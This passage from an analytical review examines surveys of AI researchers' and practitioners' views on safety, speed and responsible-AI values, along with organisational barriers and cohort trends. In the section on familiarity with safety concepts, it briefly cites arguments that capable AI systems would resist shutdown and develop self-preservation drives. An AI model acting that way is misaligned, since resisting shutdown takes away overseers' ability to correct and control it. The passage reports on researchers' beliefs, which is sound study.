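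| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The survey probably included only about seven safety researchers, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, and 1.57 is 11/7). The industry averages similarly suggest 14 people. If one of seven safety researchers had answered "agree" instead of "strongly disagree", the group's average would have risen by 0.43. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which funded the survey. The widest gaps are too large for one or two people to have caused, but they may reflect the views of people in that programme more than those of safety researchers in general.

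Industry respondents were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, yet they rejected the idea that safety work wastes time at least as firmly as the safety researchers did. They may have been thinking of reliability, which their customers pay for. Five of them (about 36%) wanted the fastest possible development.

### If AGI is coming anyway

The half of the London team's respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were significantly more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more worried about existential risk and alignment, but only one in 20 of them named this concern, so the preference for speed could come from the rest.

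Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable may conclude that delay achieves nothing, which would mean that r, the effect of delay in the earlier formula, is close to zero. They may also conclude that their own country should build it first. The influence could also run the other way, since a researcher who strongly wants AGI, or has staked a career on it, has a motive to think it certain. Or confidence in the technology might lead someone both to think AGI inevitable and to favor speed.

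The safety researchers in Field's sample were the most likely to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, and most of them wanted it "eventually, but not soon". In another sample, people who were confident that AGI is possible tended to prefer speed. The difference presumably depends on whether people also expect to be able to control AGI.

Researchers who agree that something is dangerous can still disagree about how to address it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But they were split on regulatory "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, and some explained why certain remedies could be worse than the problem. Almost all favoured more transparency.

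### Do beliefs or values explain more?

One argument that beliefs, more than values, explain preferences about speed is that researchers already agree on a lot. In Field's survey, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work was often wasteful. People who wanted AGI soon differed from people who never wanted it largely in their predictions, such as whether an off switch will work. Responses to the survey's clearest moral statement, about the welfare of AIs, were barely related to the other answers, although safety researchers agreed with it more than the rest did. Someone who changed their mind about the off switch might well change their mind about timing without caring any more or less about humanity.

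However, Field did not measure general values, so the survey could hardly have shown that they matter. Any comparison between general values and beliefs about AI would also be biased toward the beliefs about AI. Two questions about AGI in the same questionnaire will usually correlate more strongly with each other than with a person's politics, because they are about the same topic.

The best evidence that values play a role is that political views predicted what the scientists in Bao's study expected from AI. These scientists had all published research in or near the field and had access to much the same evidence. It is hard to see how a view on taxation could be evidence about whether AI will improve people's health. If values shape such beliefs, an analysis that attributes the preference for caution entirely to beliefs leaves out an earlier cause.

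The wording of Bao's questions also lets values affect the answers. To judge whether AI will give some people "too much power", a scientist has to decide how much is too much. Two scientists who predict the same distribution of power can therefore answer differently, and the survey will record this as a difference in risk belief. Part of the correlation between politics and perceived risk may come from this wording rather than from politics influencing predictions.

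For now, the evidence somewhat favors beliefs over values as the immediate reason researchers want to go faster or slower. The small percentages in Bao's results make it unlikely that political values explain most of the disagreement about risk. But no study has compared beliefs with a full profile of AI researchers' values, and the AE Studio survey, which linked liberty scores to opinions on a pause, was small and exploratory.

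### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

Field's respondents also rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

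The result that best supports that view concerns the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, which safety research directly disputes. Among people familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed with the claim, compared with 41% of everyone else. The argument that a capable system would resist shutdown might change an engineer's mind.

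It is at least as plausible that people worry first and learn the concepts later. A vision researcher who thinks catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to learn the technical term "instrumental convergence", while someone worried about catastrophe will soon come across it. The fellowship in Cambridge presumably attracted people who were already concerned and then taught them the vocabulary. And 51% of all respondents expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, more than twice the share who knew the concept well, so many people had evidently reached that conclusion without the term.

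The safety researchers also affect the 15% figure, which represents three or four people out of 20 to 26. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, so none of them can have agreed about the off switch. If all seven knew scalable oversight, leaving them out raises the figure to between 21% and 23%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people the gap could be due to chance.

Knowing the arguments about AI risk does not always make people concerned. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have both argued about these risks in public for years. Bengio thinks that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at practically zero. An experiment could settle whether knowing the arguments usually leads to concern or concern usually leads people to learn the arguments, but when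 Field had respondents read short texts on AI, their opinions barely changed.

### Working for a company one thinks dangerous

Beliefs and values don't determine conduct in a simple way, and some people who fear advanced AI help to build it. Suppose Priya, the speech recognition researcher who puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%, gets an offer to work on safety at a leading AI company. She might reason that the company will build its systems whether or not she joins, and that her work would make them slightly safer.

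The trouble is that she may also bring dangerous systems closer. Customers buy more from a company whose models behave well, and a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. If her presence lowers the risk by s, her work brings advanced AI forward by t months, and each month of lost preparation raises the risk by m, then joining reduces the risk only if

s > t × m

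If her work would lower the 10% risk by 0.001 percentage points and each lost month adds 0.1 points, speeding up the field by more than 0.01 months, or about seven hours, would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure either effect that finely, so her decision will rest on judgement, and a large salary gives her a motive to judge in the company's favour.

She may add that somebody else would take the job if she refused it. This weakens both the case against joining, because her replacement would speed up the work too, and the case for joining, because the replacement might be just as good at safety. Her decision should therefore depend on how much more she would add to speed and to safety than her replacement would. The case for joining is strongest for someone with rare skill in safety research whose job adds little to the company's speed. It is weak for a brilliant capability engineer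 who hopes to be a moderating influence, since she would speed the company up a lot and might have no say over releases.

Priya also has to compare the job with her alternatives. If she could do the same safety research at a university without speeding up AI development, she should stay there, even if joining the company would be better than doing nothing. The company may carry on without any one employee, but it would probably slow down if several hundred of the people best able to build these systems refused to work there.

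Two people who both put the risk at 10% may disagree about s and t, and as a result one may work at an AI company while the other protests outside it. An outsider therefore can't infer much about a researcher's risk beliefs from her employer.

### A study that would separate values from beliefs

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from values, researchers would have to measure respondents' values before mentioning AI, then make their beliefs about AI as similar as possible. They could give Schwartz's portraits to alignment and capability researchers as part of a general survey of professionals, then ask them about AI some weeks later.

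In the later questionnaire, respondents would first consider a real decision, such as whether the leading AI companies should hold back their next models for three months. They would say what they would do, how likely they think serious harm is, how much a delay would help and what would be lost by waiting. They would then get the invented case of Ines and Tomas's hospital tool, with all the numbers supplied and the chance of harm varied at random.

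Suppose 70% of alignment researchers and 30% of capability researchers would delay the real models, but 55% and 45% would delay the models in an invented case where everyone is given the same numbers. The gap falls from 40 points to 10, which suggests that different beliefs caused most of the original gap.

Researchers can also use the invented case to measure w for groups of respondents. If a group starts to favour delay when the chance of harm reaches 2%, its w is about 1, because 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 equals the 10 lives lost by waiting. If it switches at 0.2%, its w is about 10. If people who had scored high on universalism weeks earlier showed a higher w, that would be good evidence that values have a direct effect, which is c in the model.

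The questionnaire should vary work setting separately. A random half of the respondents could imagine that they own shares in the company, and the other half that they advise a hospital regulator. If the imaginary shareholders are more willing to release the product, their interests have affected their priorities. All respondents should then say how likely they really thought the harm was. If the shareholders give lower figures than the regulator's advisers, self-interest has affected their priorities partly by making them think the harm is less likely.

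The researchers could also check whether beliefs affect priorities by showing a random half of the sample new, credible test results from a real model before asking about the delay. If this raised estimates of the danger but not support for the delay, beliefs would matter less than they seem to.

Some respondents will not accept the numbers in the invented case. An engineer who considers such products harmless may find "2%" ridiculous and answer as if the chance were zero. The study would then count a belief about the risk as a value, so it should report results separately for people whose own estimate was close to the figure they were given.

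## What practitioners value in product work, and what their organisations let them do

Practitioners' decisions include whether a known flaw in a product can wait until the next release. The main direct comparison of their values with the public's is *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, a 2022 survey in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked respondents what matters in an AI system.

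### Five values out of twelve

Jakesch and colleagues surveyed three groups in the United States. The survey company Qualtrics recruited the first, 743 members of the public who matched the census on gender, age, race, region and household income. The second was 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and often label the data that AI models learn from. The third was 175 practitioners, of whom 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at a large technology company. After dropping people who failed more than one attention check, the team had 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners.

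Respondents first picked the five values they thought most important for AI systems from a list of twelve: safety, performance, privacy, accountability, fairness, transparency, autonomy, inclusiveness, dignity, solidarity, social good and sustainability. In the representative sample of the public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered much like the public. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

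Some of this contrast may come from the format. Everyone picks exactly five values, so a group that picks some values more often has to pick others less often. A practitioner who chooses fairness, inclusiveness and dignity has used three of her five choices on closely related ideas, and may leave out safety even though she cares about it as much as anyone.

The survey also described a safe system as one that "performs reliably and safely", whose developers try to prevent physical, emotional and psychological harm. An engineer who counts reliability as part of performance may have felt that performance already covered much of this definition. The definition doesn't mention catastrophe, so her answer doesn't show what she thinks about extinction.

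In the second task, respondents rated seven of the values separately for particular products, so they could rate more than one value highly. One product was a clinic's system that predicted disease and automatically adjusted thousands of treatment plans. The others decided loan applications for a bank, matched advertisements to viewers and recommended films.

Here too, practitioners rated safety, privacy, accountability, fairness and transparency significantly lower than the public did, even after Jakesch and colleagues controlled for the product and the respondent's gender, ethnicity, age, education, politics and relevant experience. The gap was about 0.25 standard deviations for safety and about 0.4 for accountability, based on the variation these factors left unexplained.

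Practitioners therefore rated fairness lower than comparable members of the public did, but were more likely to put it in their top five. Mara and Jonas, the two invented respondents to Schwartz's questionnaire, differed in the same way, so the top-five result does not show that practitioners care more about fairness than other people do.

The type of product affected ratings more than whether the respondent was a practitioner or a member of the public. Ratings of fairness were lower for the film service than for the bank, and this difference was about three times the difference between practitioners and the public. In a survey about "AI" in general, each respondent has to imagine a product, and a practitioner who works on film recommendations may imagine something much less dangerous than a patient does.

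In the third task, respondents said what a product team should do when two values conflict. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of performance. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. No question asked respondents to weigh safety against accuracy, revenue or a launch date, so the survey did not measure how strongly they prioritise safety.

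The make-up of the groups explains part of the differences. Women and Black respondents gave higher ratings, and both made up a smaller share of practitioners (40% against 52% for women, 2.2% against 15% for Black respondents). Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 15% of the gap between practitioners' ratings and the higher ones. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%), which explains about 27% of the difference over fairness. Recruiting through Twitter may explain some of the rest, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI values have probably followed the arguments there about biased algorithms.

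### Why other surveys rank fairness lower

Deng and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2025, found four surveys that compared how practitioners rank such values. They report that privacy came first across all four. This is compatible with the Jakesch survey, in which practitioners rated privacy lower than the public did, since practitioners could still rank it above other values.

The surveys differ on how highly practitioners rank fairness and transparency. Jakesch and colleagues (2022) and Khan and colleagues (2023) found both among the higher priorities, while Pant and colleagues (2024) and Olson and colleagues (2025) found them below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility. Deng and colleagues attributed this to differences in context and sampling.

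Nationality is one possible explanation, since the Jakesch sample was American and racial bias in algorithms is a prominent subject in American politics. Deng and colleagues describe a comparison by Di (2023), which found that American technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers expected it to narrow income gaps between regions. Pant and colleagues found that the Australian government's AI ethics principles had shaped what practitioners there knew about the subject.

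Occupation could matter as well. Olson and colleagues studied ethics in software development, and an engineer who gets called at night when a system fails has good reason to put reliability near the top. The wording may add to the difference, because listing reliability and safety separately gives them two chances to rank above fairness, while the Jakesch survey gave them one.

The four surveys can't establish a trend in practitioners' interest in fairness, because they covered different people and used different questions. Fairness ranks high only in the two older surveys, which might suggest that interest has fallen, but another comparison in the review suggests the opposite. A larger share of practitioners called fairness an important concern in a 2024 survey by Oldfield than in a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues.

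### Who notices a problem

A practitioner's priorities reach users only if they affect a product. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about how priorities come to affect products. The team recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants recommend others, and chose only people whose work already involved responsible AI. Most were in the United States.

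Eleven of the 26 did this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Some volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go live, occasionally risking their careers. In several organisations, managers set up a full-time team only after they saw what the volunteers had found.

Varanasi and Goyal describe similar people in *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023). They interviewed 23 practitioners from ten organisations between April and June 2022, using a recruitment agency to get a mix of genders, roles, sectors and company sizes. Eight of the practitioners had started or experienced efforts that came from ordinary staff. One programme manager called the people behind such efforts "responsible innovation vigilantes".

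Some practitioners took on responsible AI work for reasons other than conviction. A product manager at an energy company had read about the subject out of interest. When a legal requirement approached and colleagues avoided the extra work, the job fell to the product manager, the only one who knew something about it. Teams also learned of problems from customers. A user experience researcher in finance described a team that added many explanations of its model's output to be transparent, then learned from feedback that the explanations made people trust the feature too much.

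Both studies recruited people who were already trying to act on such values, so they can't show how many of the participants' colleagues saw the same flaws and said nothing, or how many didn't see them. Many may not have known enough to see them, since more than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners, including some whose job it was, lacked the expertise for this work.

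In one of those studies, practitioners tried to prevent sex bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails, because a model can pick up much of the same information from other data, such as a person's job history. A practitioner who cares a great deal about fairness may therefore delete the column, believe she has dealt with the problem, and still build a biased product, without any pressure from her employer.

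### Who can act on it

People who notice a problem often can't fix it themselves. Several of the practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought managers listened to them because of their own seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but said that "more senior people are making the decisions" and that colleagues did not welcome scrutiny. Others relied on personal connections, including one who collected screenshots of a system's bad results and shared them with influential colleagues.

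Management decisions could also leave engineers with little to discuss. An engineer at a large technology company told Varanasi and Goyal that conversations about a model's values "happened above my pay grade". Management had already chosen the values when the project reached the engineer, who only had to implement them.

Central control did help with the values that management had chosen. Eighteen of the 23 practitioners were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which compliance departments and specialist staff often supported. Newer or vaguer aims, including avoiding harm, had less support. A team worried about an unfamiliar danger might not know whom to ask, and the manager of one company's advisory programme admitted that some teams who needed its help had never heard of it.

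The lone volunteer of 2019 is less typical now. Deng and colleagues find that more studies since 2023 describe official responsible AI jobs, compulsory checks and oversight committees, and that some companies have a standard procedure for testing fairness. But they report that boards that review algorithms are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority. Someone hired to find problems may still have no power over the release.

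### What a fix does to the schedule

Fairness problems take a lot of work to fix late in development. A machine learning engineer told Varanasi and Goyal that these problems usually begin in the data, so fixing one can mean rebuilding the model "from the ground-up". The team may have to collect the data again, and if it adds details such as ethnicity to check for bias, it has to protect that information too. One programme manager said teams often create a privacy problem this way without realising it.

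A content designer at a health technology company had about a month before publication and asked a knowledgeable colleague what the bare minimum was. Sometimes the colleague said the work would take another month or much longer.

The formula for Ines and Tomas's hospital tool shows how timing can change a decision even if nobody's values or beliefs about risk change. Suppose a colleague puts the chance of serious harm at 1 in 100, so she expects the extra testing to save 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 lives. She supports the testing if the team plans for it from the start and it delays the release by only two weeks, because that delay would lead to about 1.5 deaths. She opposes it if the team leaves it to the end and it takes the full three months, because the delay would then lead to 10 deaths. An outsider who saw only her opposition might think she was careless about safety.

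Rakova and colleagues heard practitioners argue to their managers that dealing with a risk before launch is much cheaper than dealing with it afterwards. The argument works only if someone looks for the risk early. According to Deng and colleagues, the people who evaluate a system for bias or privacy problems often must work within a timetable and budget that product teams have already set. Some said they had time for only a superficial check.

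### What counts as success

Most people in the Rakova study said their organisations judged them on work that brings in revenue. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and the rate at which customers left, and responsible AI staff had to describe their own results in these terms. Prevented harm is hard to describe this way. If an engineer stops a loan system from wrongly rejecting applicants, the bank has no record of the complaints it would have received. Volunteers also had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews, so time spent on it could count against them.

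Practitioners' values sometimes competed with measures other than money. Two practitioners in the Varanasi and Goyal study went out of their way to suggest new methods for understanding how a model reaches its results. Their teammates often argued for accuracy instead, which was easier and took less computing. Three others described setting aside values they had no standard way to measure. The pressure in these cases came from colleagues, who may have thought they were just being practical.

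Practitioners have learned to present safety and fairness as things the company already wants. Some of Rakova's interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Deng and colleagues list customer demand, long-term profit and regulation as other arguments that win support, and some companies have made documentation part of staff assessments. These appeals help win funding and staff, but they work best for harms that a journalist, a customer or a regulator would notice. A company has little commercial reason to act when its system treats a small group of users badly and they don't know it.

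A company may also value such work because it helps sales. A research director who was helping teams make language models explainable worried that the real purpose was to persuade customers to trust the software, whether or not it deserved trust. Two others in the same study had similar fears about privacy and trust.

### Who makes the final decision

Varanasi and Goyal describe a team that was building a model to automate street lighting for a client in the energy sector. The team wanted the model to prioritise high-crime areas, where a blackout would be most dangerous. The client replied that people in those areas often damaged the lights on purpose, so repairs there would only create a backlog. The request went on a list of things to do later, and the team stopped pursuing it.

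This was partly a conflict between safety and efficiency, but the client had also made a factual claim, that vandals would soon undo the repairs. If the client was right, r in the earlier formula was small, and the team's plan would have protected few people. Varanasi and Goyal heard only the team's side, which is not enough to tell whether the client was right.

People who raise concerns can be wrong, and a manager who overrules them may be better informed rather than indifferent. Another participant, who worked on health recommendations, pointed out that some ethnic groups have a higher risk of certain diseases. A model that predicts more illness in such a group may look biased when it is correct, and "correcting" it could deprive patients of care.

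Rakova and colleagues discussed remedies at a workshop during a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups worked through an invented company's problems. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. The participants were unusually interested in responsible AI, and the workshop did not test the idea in a real company.

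The more people who hold this kind of veto, the more often good products will be blocked. Suppose ten people can each stop a product, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one. If they judge independently, at least one of them will object to about 40% of good products (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Requiring two objections would cut this to about 9%, but a person who alone had spotted a real danger could no longer stop the release.

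### Does culture matter more than personal values?

Many people who study responsible AI believe that an organisation's culture matters more than the values of the people in it. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) lend this some support in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and then discussed the findings with four people who work on AI. They recruited participants through their own contacts, online forums and professional networks. About half of the survey respondents worked in software development without AI, so the results are only a rough guide to AI teams.

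Most respondents said that their personal values strongly influenced their work and matched their employer's. But when participants described particular situations, they spoke of limited time, high costs and companies reluctant to spend money on ethics. Murali Rani and colleagues conclude that a strong ethical culture is critical because personal values guide decisions but organisations can override those values.

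If values and culture match, however, the survey can't separate their effects. An engineer who cares about privacy and works for a company that protects it will behave well, and either fact could be the reason. Murali Rani and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have presented their organisations too favourably. The four experts agreed that culture was important, but they had already heard the findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent answer would be.

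The review by Deng and colleagues supports the claim more broadly. More than 120 of its 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint recurs from 2019 to 2025. So many practitioners in so many companies are very unlikely to have imagined the pressure.

But this number shows how widespread the complaint is, not how much difference the pressure makes. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, and only two reported controlled experiments. People who wanted more testing than their company allowed will remember the company as the obstacle, while those who wanted less testing and got less have no complaint and little reason to volunteer for an interview about responsible AI.

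Practitioners may also blame their organisation for choices that they shared. In the Varanasi and Goyal study, teams set aside some unfamiliar values without being forced to by managers, and the team that gave up on the street lights made that choice itself. Interviewers could check such accounts by talking to several people about the same decision, but Rakova and colleagues spoke to 26 people at 19 organisations, an average of fewer than two at each. Their study therefore had little chance of finding out whether a manager would have said that the engineers never made a proper case.

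"Culture" is also used loosely for several different things. The obstacles practitioners describe most concretely are too few staff, too little time, no authority and the wrong targets, and a company could change any of these without changing what its employees believe. Much of the culture around privacy, for example, seems to have followed a change in the law. Many European practitioners told researchers that they knew about privacy because of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Companies set up departments to comply, and privacy became a normal part of the job.

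Laws and departments can also produce paperwork that changes nothing. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies feared that their procedures were becoming a box-ticking exercise. Personal values still matter, because someone has to care whether a test is a good one.

The evidence on company size is mixed, which supports treating culture and resources separately. Murali Rani and colleagues suggest that ethics may be more central to small companies and more bureaucratic in large ones. Deng and colleagues find that start-ups have more trouble than large technology companies in supporting responsible AI work. Both may be right, since people in a small company can share a commitment to ethics but lack the time to act on it.

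Personal values probably matter most when staff decide whether to report a flaw, and organisational power when the company decides whether to fix it. If staff could spot 100 serious flaws in a year, but reported only 40 and managers fixed a tenth of those, 4 would be fixed. Hiring more conscientious people, who reported 80, would raise that to 8. Keeping the same staff but giving reviewers the power to insist, so that half of the reported flaws were fixed, would raise it to 20. Power matters more in this example, but if managers already fixed 90% of reported flaws and staff reported only 10 flaws, the company would gain far more from people who speak up.

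The interviews suggest that at many companies, concerns often reach someone and then stall, but they don't show what percentage do. A company could estimate this from its own records by following each concern for a year and noting who raised it, when, and whether the product changed, though this would miss flaws that nobody reported.

The leading AI companies may differ too. Deng and colleagues caution that most of their evidence comes from older kinds of AI, and they call for research on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make these decisions. Staff there work under intense competition on systems that other companies build into their own products. If a bank's engineers notice a flaw, it may have come from a model supplier whose decisions they can't see, and the supplier may never learn how the model affected the bank's customers.

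## Change over careers and between cohorts

In 2016, 49% of the AI researchers who answered a question from AI Impacts wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did at the time. In December 2024 the figure was 72%. The two surveys mostly questioned different people, so the share could have risen even if no researcher changed their mind.

### Why an average can rise

People's views may change as they get older or more senior, which is an *age effect*. Those who join a field later may arrive with different views and keep them, which is a *cohort effect*. An event such as the launch of ChatGPT may change everyone's views at once, which is a *period effect*. Survey results may also differ because the surveys reached different kinds of people.

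The reason today's students worry about AI matters for predicting how careful the industry will be. If worry fades with seniority, these students will be relaxed by the time they run research groups. If it is particular to their cohort, they will still be worried when they become managers. If an event caused it, another event could reverse it.

Statistics alone cannot fully separate age, cohort and period effects, because a researcher's years of experience always equal the year of the survey minus the year she entered the field. Suppose an analyst fits

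support = a × experience + c × entry year + p × survey year

Survey data alone cannot separate the linear effects of experience (a), survey year (p) and entry year (c) on researchers' views. Experience + entry year − survey year is always zero, so an analyst can add any number t to both a and c, and subtract t from p, without changing any prediction. One set of estimates might imply that researchers become less worried with experience while events make everyone more worried, and another that neither happens, and both would fit equally well. To choose between them, the analyst needs an outside assumption, such as that ageing changes views gradually, so a sudden jump in every age group must come from an event.

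### How stable values are in adulthood

The same problem affects the evidence on personal values. In the European data described earlier, older people cared more about tradition and less about stimulation. This could mean that people become more traditional as they age, or that people born in the 1940s have always been more traditional than those born later.

Psychologists who have followed the same adults over years have generally found that values change slowly. They distinguish *rank-order stability*, in which people who care more about achievement than their peers still do so years later, from *mean-level stability*, in which the group's average stays the same. A group can have one without the other. For example, if everyone's concern for security grew by the same small amount each year, the average would rise but the ranking would not change.

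People's answers to Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire shift somewhat even within weeks, and this unreliability makes their values look more changeable than they are. Suppose scores on one value correlate at 0.75 when people retake the questionnaire after a few weeks and at 0.60 after ten years. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives 0.80, which is a better estimate than 0.60 of how stable the value was over the decade.

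People in different occupations could hold different values because they choose work that suits them or because the work changes them. Psychologists have followed police recruits and university students through their training, and found that the newcomers' values mostly fitted the new setting from the start. They saw more signs of change in emigrants, whose whole lives had changed. None of this research is about AI workers. A first job at an AI company is probably more like police training than emigration, though it might resemble both for someone who moves to San Francisco and whose friends all work in the same industry.

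If values are this stable, a change in values is unlikely to explain a large shift in researchers' opinions within a few years. It is more likely that their beliefs about AI changed, or that different people were working in the field.

### One question, four surveys

AI Impacts asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, and defines that research as work aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results of the first three surveys, and Portfolio gives those of the fourth. The last column shows the year by which respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

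| Survey | Publication venues | Respondents in all | Want safety research prioritised more | Forecast for machines that do every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 49% | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | 68% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

Only some respondents got the safety question (167 in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023). Allowing for sampling error, the rise between 2016 and 2022 was between 10 and 28 percentage points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. The two later rises, of two points each, could easily be due to chance.

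Nearly all of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers also saw two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. These events are the most obvious candidate for a period effect, and they changed what researchers expected of the technology. The forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer, but support for safety research hardly changed. One reason may be that support was already high. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) recorded 36% for "more", 34% for "much more", 22% for "about the same" and 8% for less.

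A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues falls in the long gap between the first two rows of the table. They invited 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 524 responded. A strong majority of respondents wanted safety research to have priority. This suggests that much of the increase had happened by then, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models.

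### Did the sample change?

AI Impacts' switch from two venues to six in 2023 is the most visible change in its method, but it is not a serious problem. The big increase came before the switch, and respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

The falling response rate is harder to dismiss. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 21% of the 1,634 authors invited in 2016 took part. The rate fell to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If people who favour safety research are more likely to keep responding, support will seem to grow as others drop out. This would explain the whole rise from 2016 to 2022 only if supporters were as likely as others to respond in 2016 but 2.2 times as likely in 2022. That seems too large a change, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

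The AI safety community also grew, and its members may be especially keen to take the survey. But AI Impacts reports that only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and this group would include nearly all the safety researchers who responded. Even if everyone in the group wanted more safety research, removing them all would lower the 2023 figure only from 70% to about 67%.

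The wording of the question has scarcely changed. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI models, which made no difference to the results. But the question asks about priority compared with the present, so its reference point has changed. A researcher who has always thought that safety should get a tenth of the field's effort would answer "about the same" if it got a tenth in 2016. If spending on capabilities then grew so fast that safety's share fell to a twentieth, she would answer "more". Her answers would suggest a change of mind, even though her values and her view of the right balance had stayed the same. If she thought instead of the total amount of safety research, which has grown, she might go from "more" to "about the same" without becoming any less concerned.

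### When nobody changes their mind

AI Impacts' survey series is a repeated cross-section, in which it asks a different sample of researchers the same questions each time. Some researchers have probably answered more than once, but the published percentages don't show how any one person's answers changed.

Between the first two surveys, in 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose from 49% to 68%. A cohort effect alone could have produced this rise. Suppose a field had 100 researchers in 2016, of whom 49 wanted more safety research, and by 2022 another 200 had joined, of whom 155 wanted more. If nobody left or changed their opinion, support would be 204 out of 300, or 68%. This requires 77.5% support among the newcomers, which is not an extreme figure.

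Individuals can also change their minds while the total stays the same. Suppose that over the next two years, the number of the original 100 who want more safety research falls from 49 to 40, and worried newcomers replace some of the indifferent ones. The total could still be 68%. An unchanged total, like the one from 2022 to 2024, therefore doesn't prove that people's opinions were stable.

The newcomer explanation can be tested without following individual researchers over time. If it were correct, support among researchers who had entered the field by 2016 would still be about 49% in the later surveys. AI Impacts has published its anonymised 2023 answers, and it asked respondents how long they had worked in their field, so an analyst could select those with seven or more years of experience. If their support were, say, 65%, newcomers could not be the whole explanation. Either some experienced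 researchers must have changed their minds, or the unconcerned ones had stopped publishing or answering the survey.

### Junior and senior researchers

AI Impacts has published a breakdown by seniority for a question about risk, but not for the question about safety research. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from advanced AI. The share was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with twenty or more.

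These groups overlap, since people with twenty years in their field also count among those with ten and five, and this hides some of the contrast. If half the respondents had under five years, 61% of that half must have given 5% or more for the total to reach 57.8%. That would be about 13 points higher than the share among the veterans.

Other measures of seniority show a smaller difference. The share was 59.0% among people with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3% among those with at least 10,000. It was 54.7% among people who had started a doctorate by 2003, compared with 48.0% among the veterans, though both groups had research careers of about twenty years by 2023. The two groups must overlap considerably, but the first also includes people who joined their present field later, from physics or statistics, for example. To explain the higher share, these people would have to be more worried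 than those who had always worked in the field. Time spent in one field may therefore matter more than age, although the oldest groups are presumably small and a few dozen people could account for the gap.

Even a well-established gap in concern between junior and senior researchers in 2023 could have several causes. Senior researchers may have seen enough predictions fail to doubt new ones. They may have entered the field when nobody discussed catastrophe and never taken up the subject. Or the worried ones may have left for companies that publish little, so surveys that recruit published authors would no longer invite them.

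Research covers students even less well. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their Georgia Tech students with the public, but not with professors or engineers. Most of the alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey were under 30, which shows who joins a new field but not much about how their opinions change as they get older. It is therefore unknown whether young researchers give safety more priority than older ones.

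### More safety research, but not less speed

The rise since 2016 isn't a general move towards caution. AI Impacts also asks respondents what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming any change in pace affects all projects equally.

| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
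| Faster | 38% | 34% |

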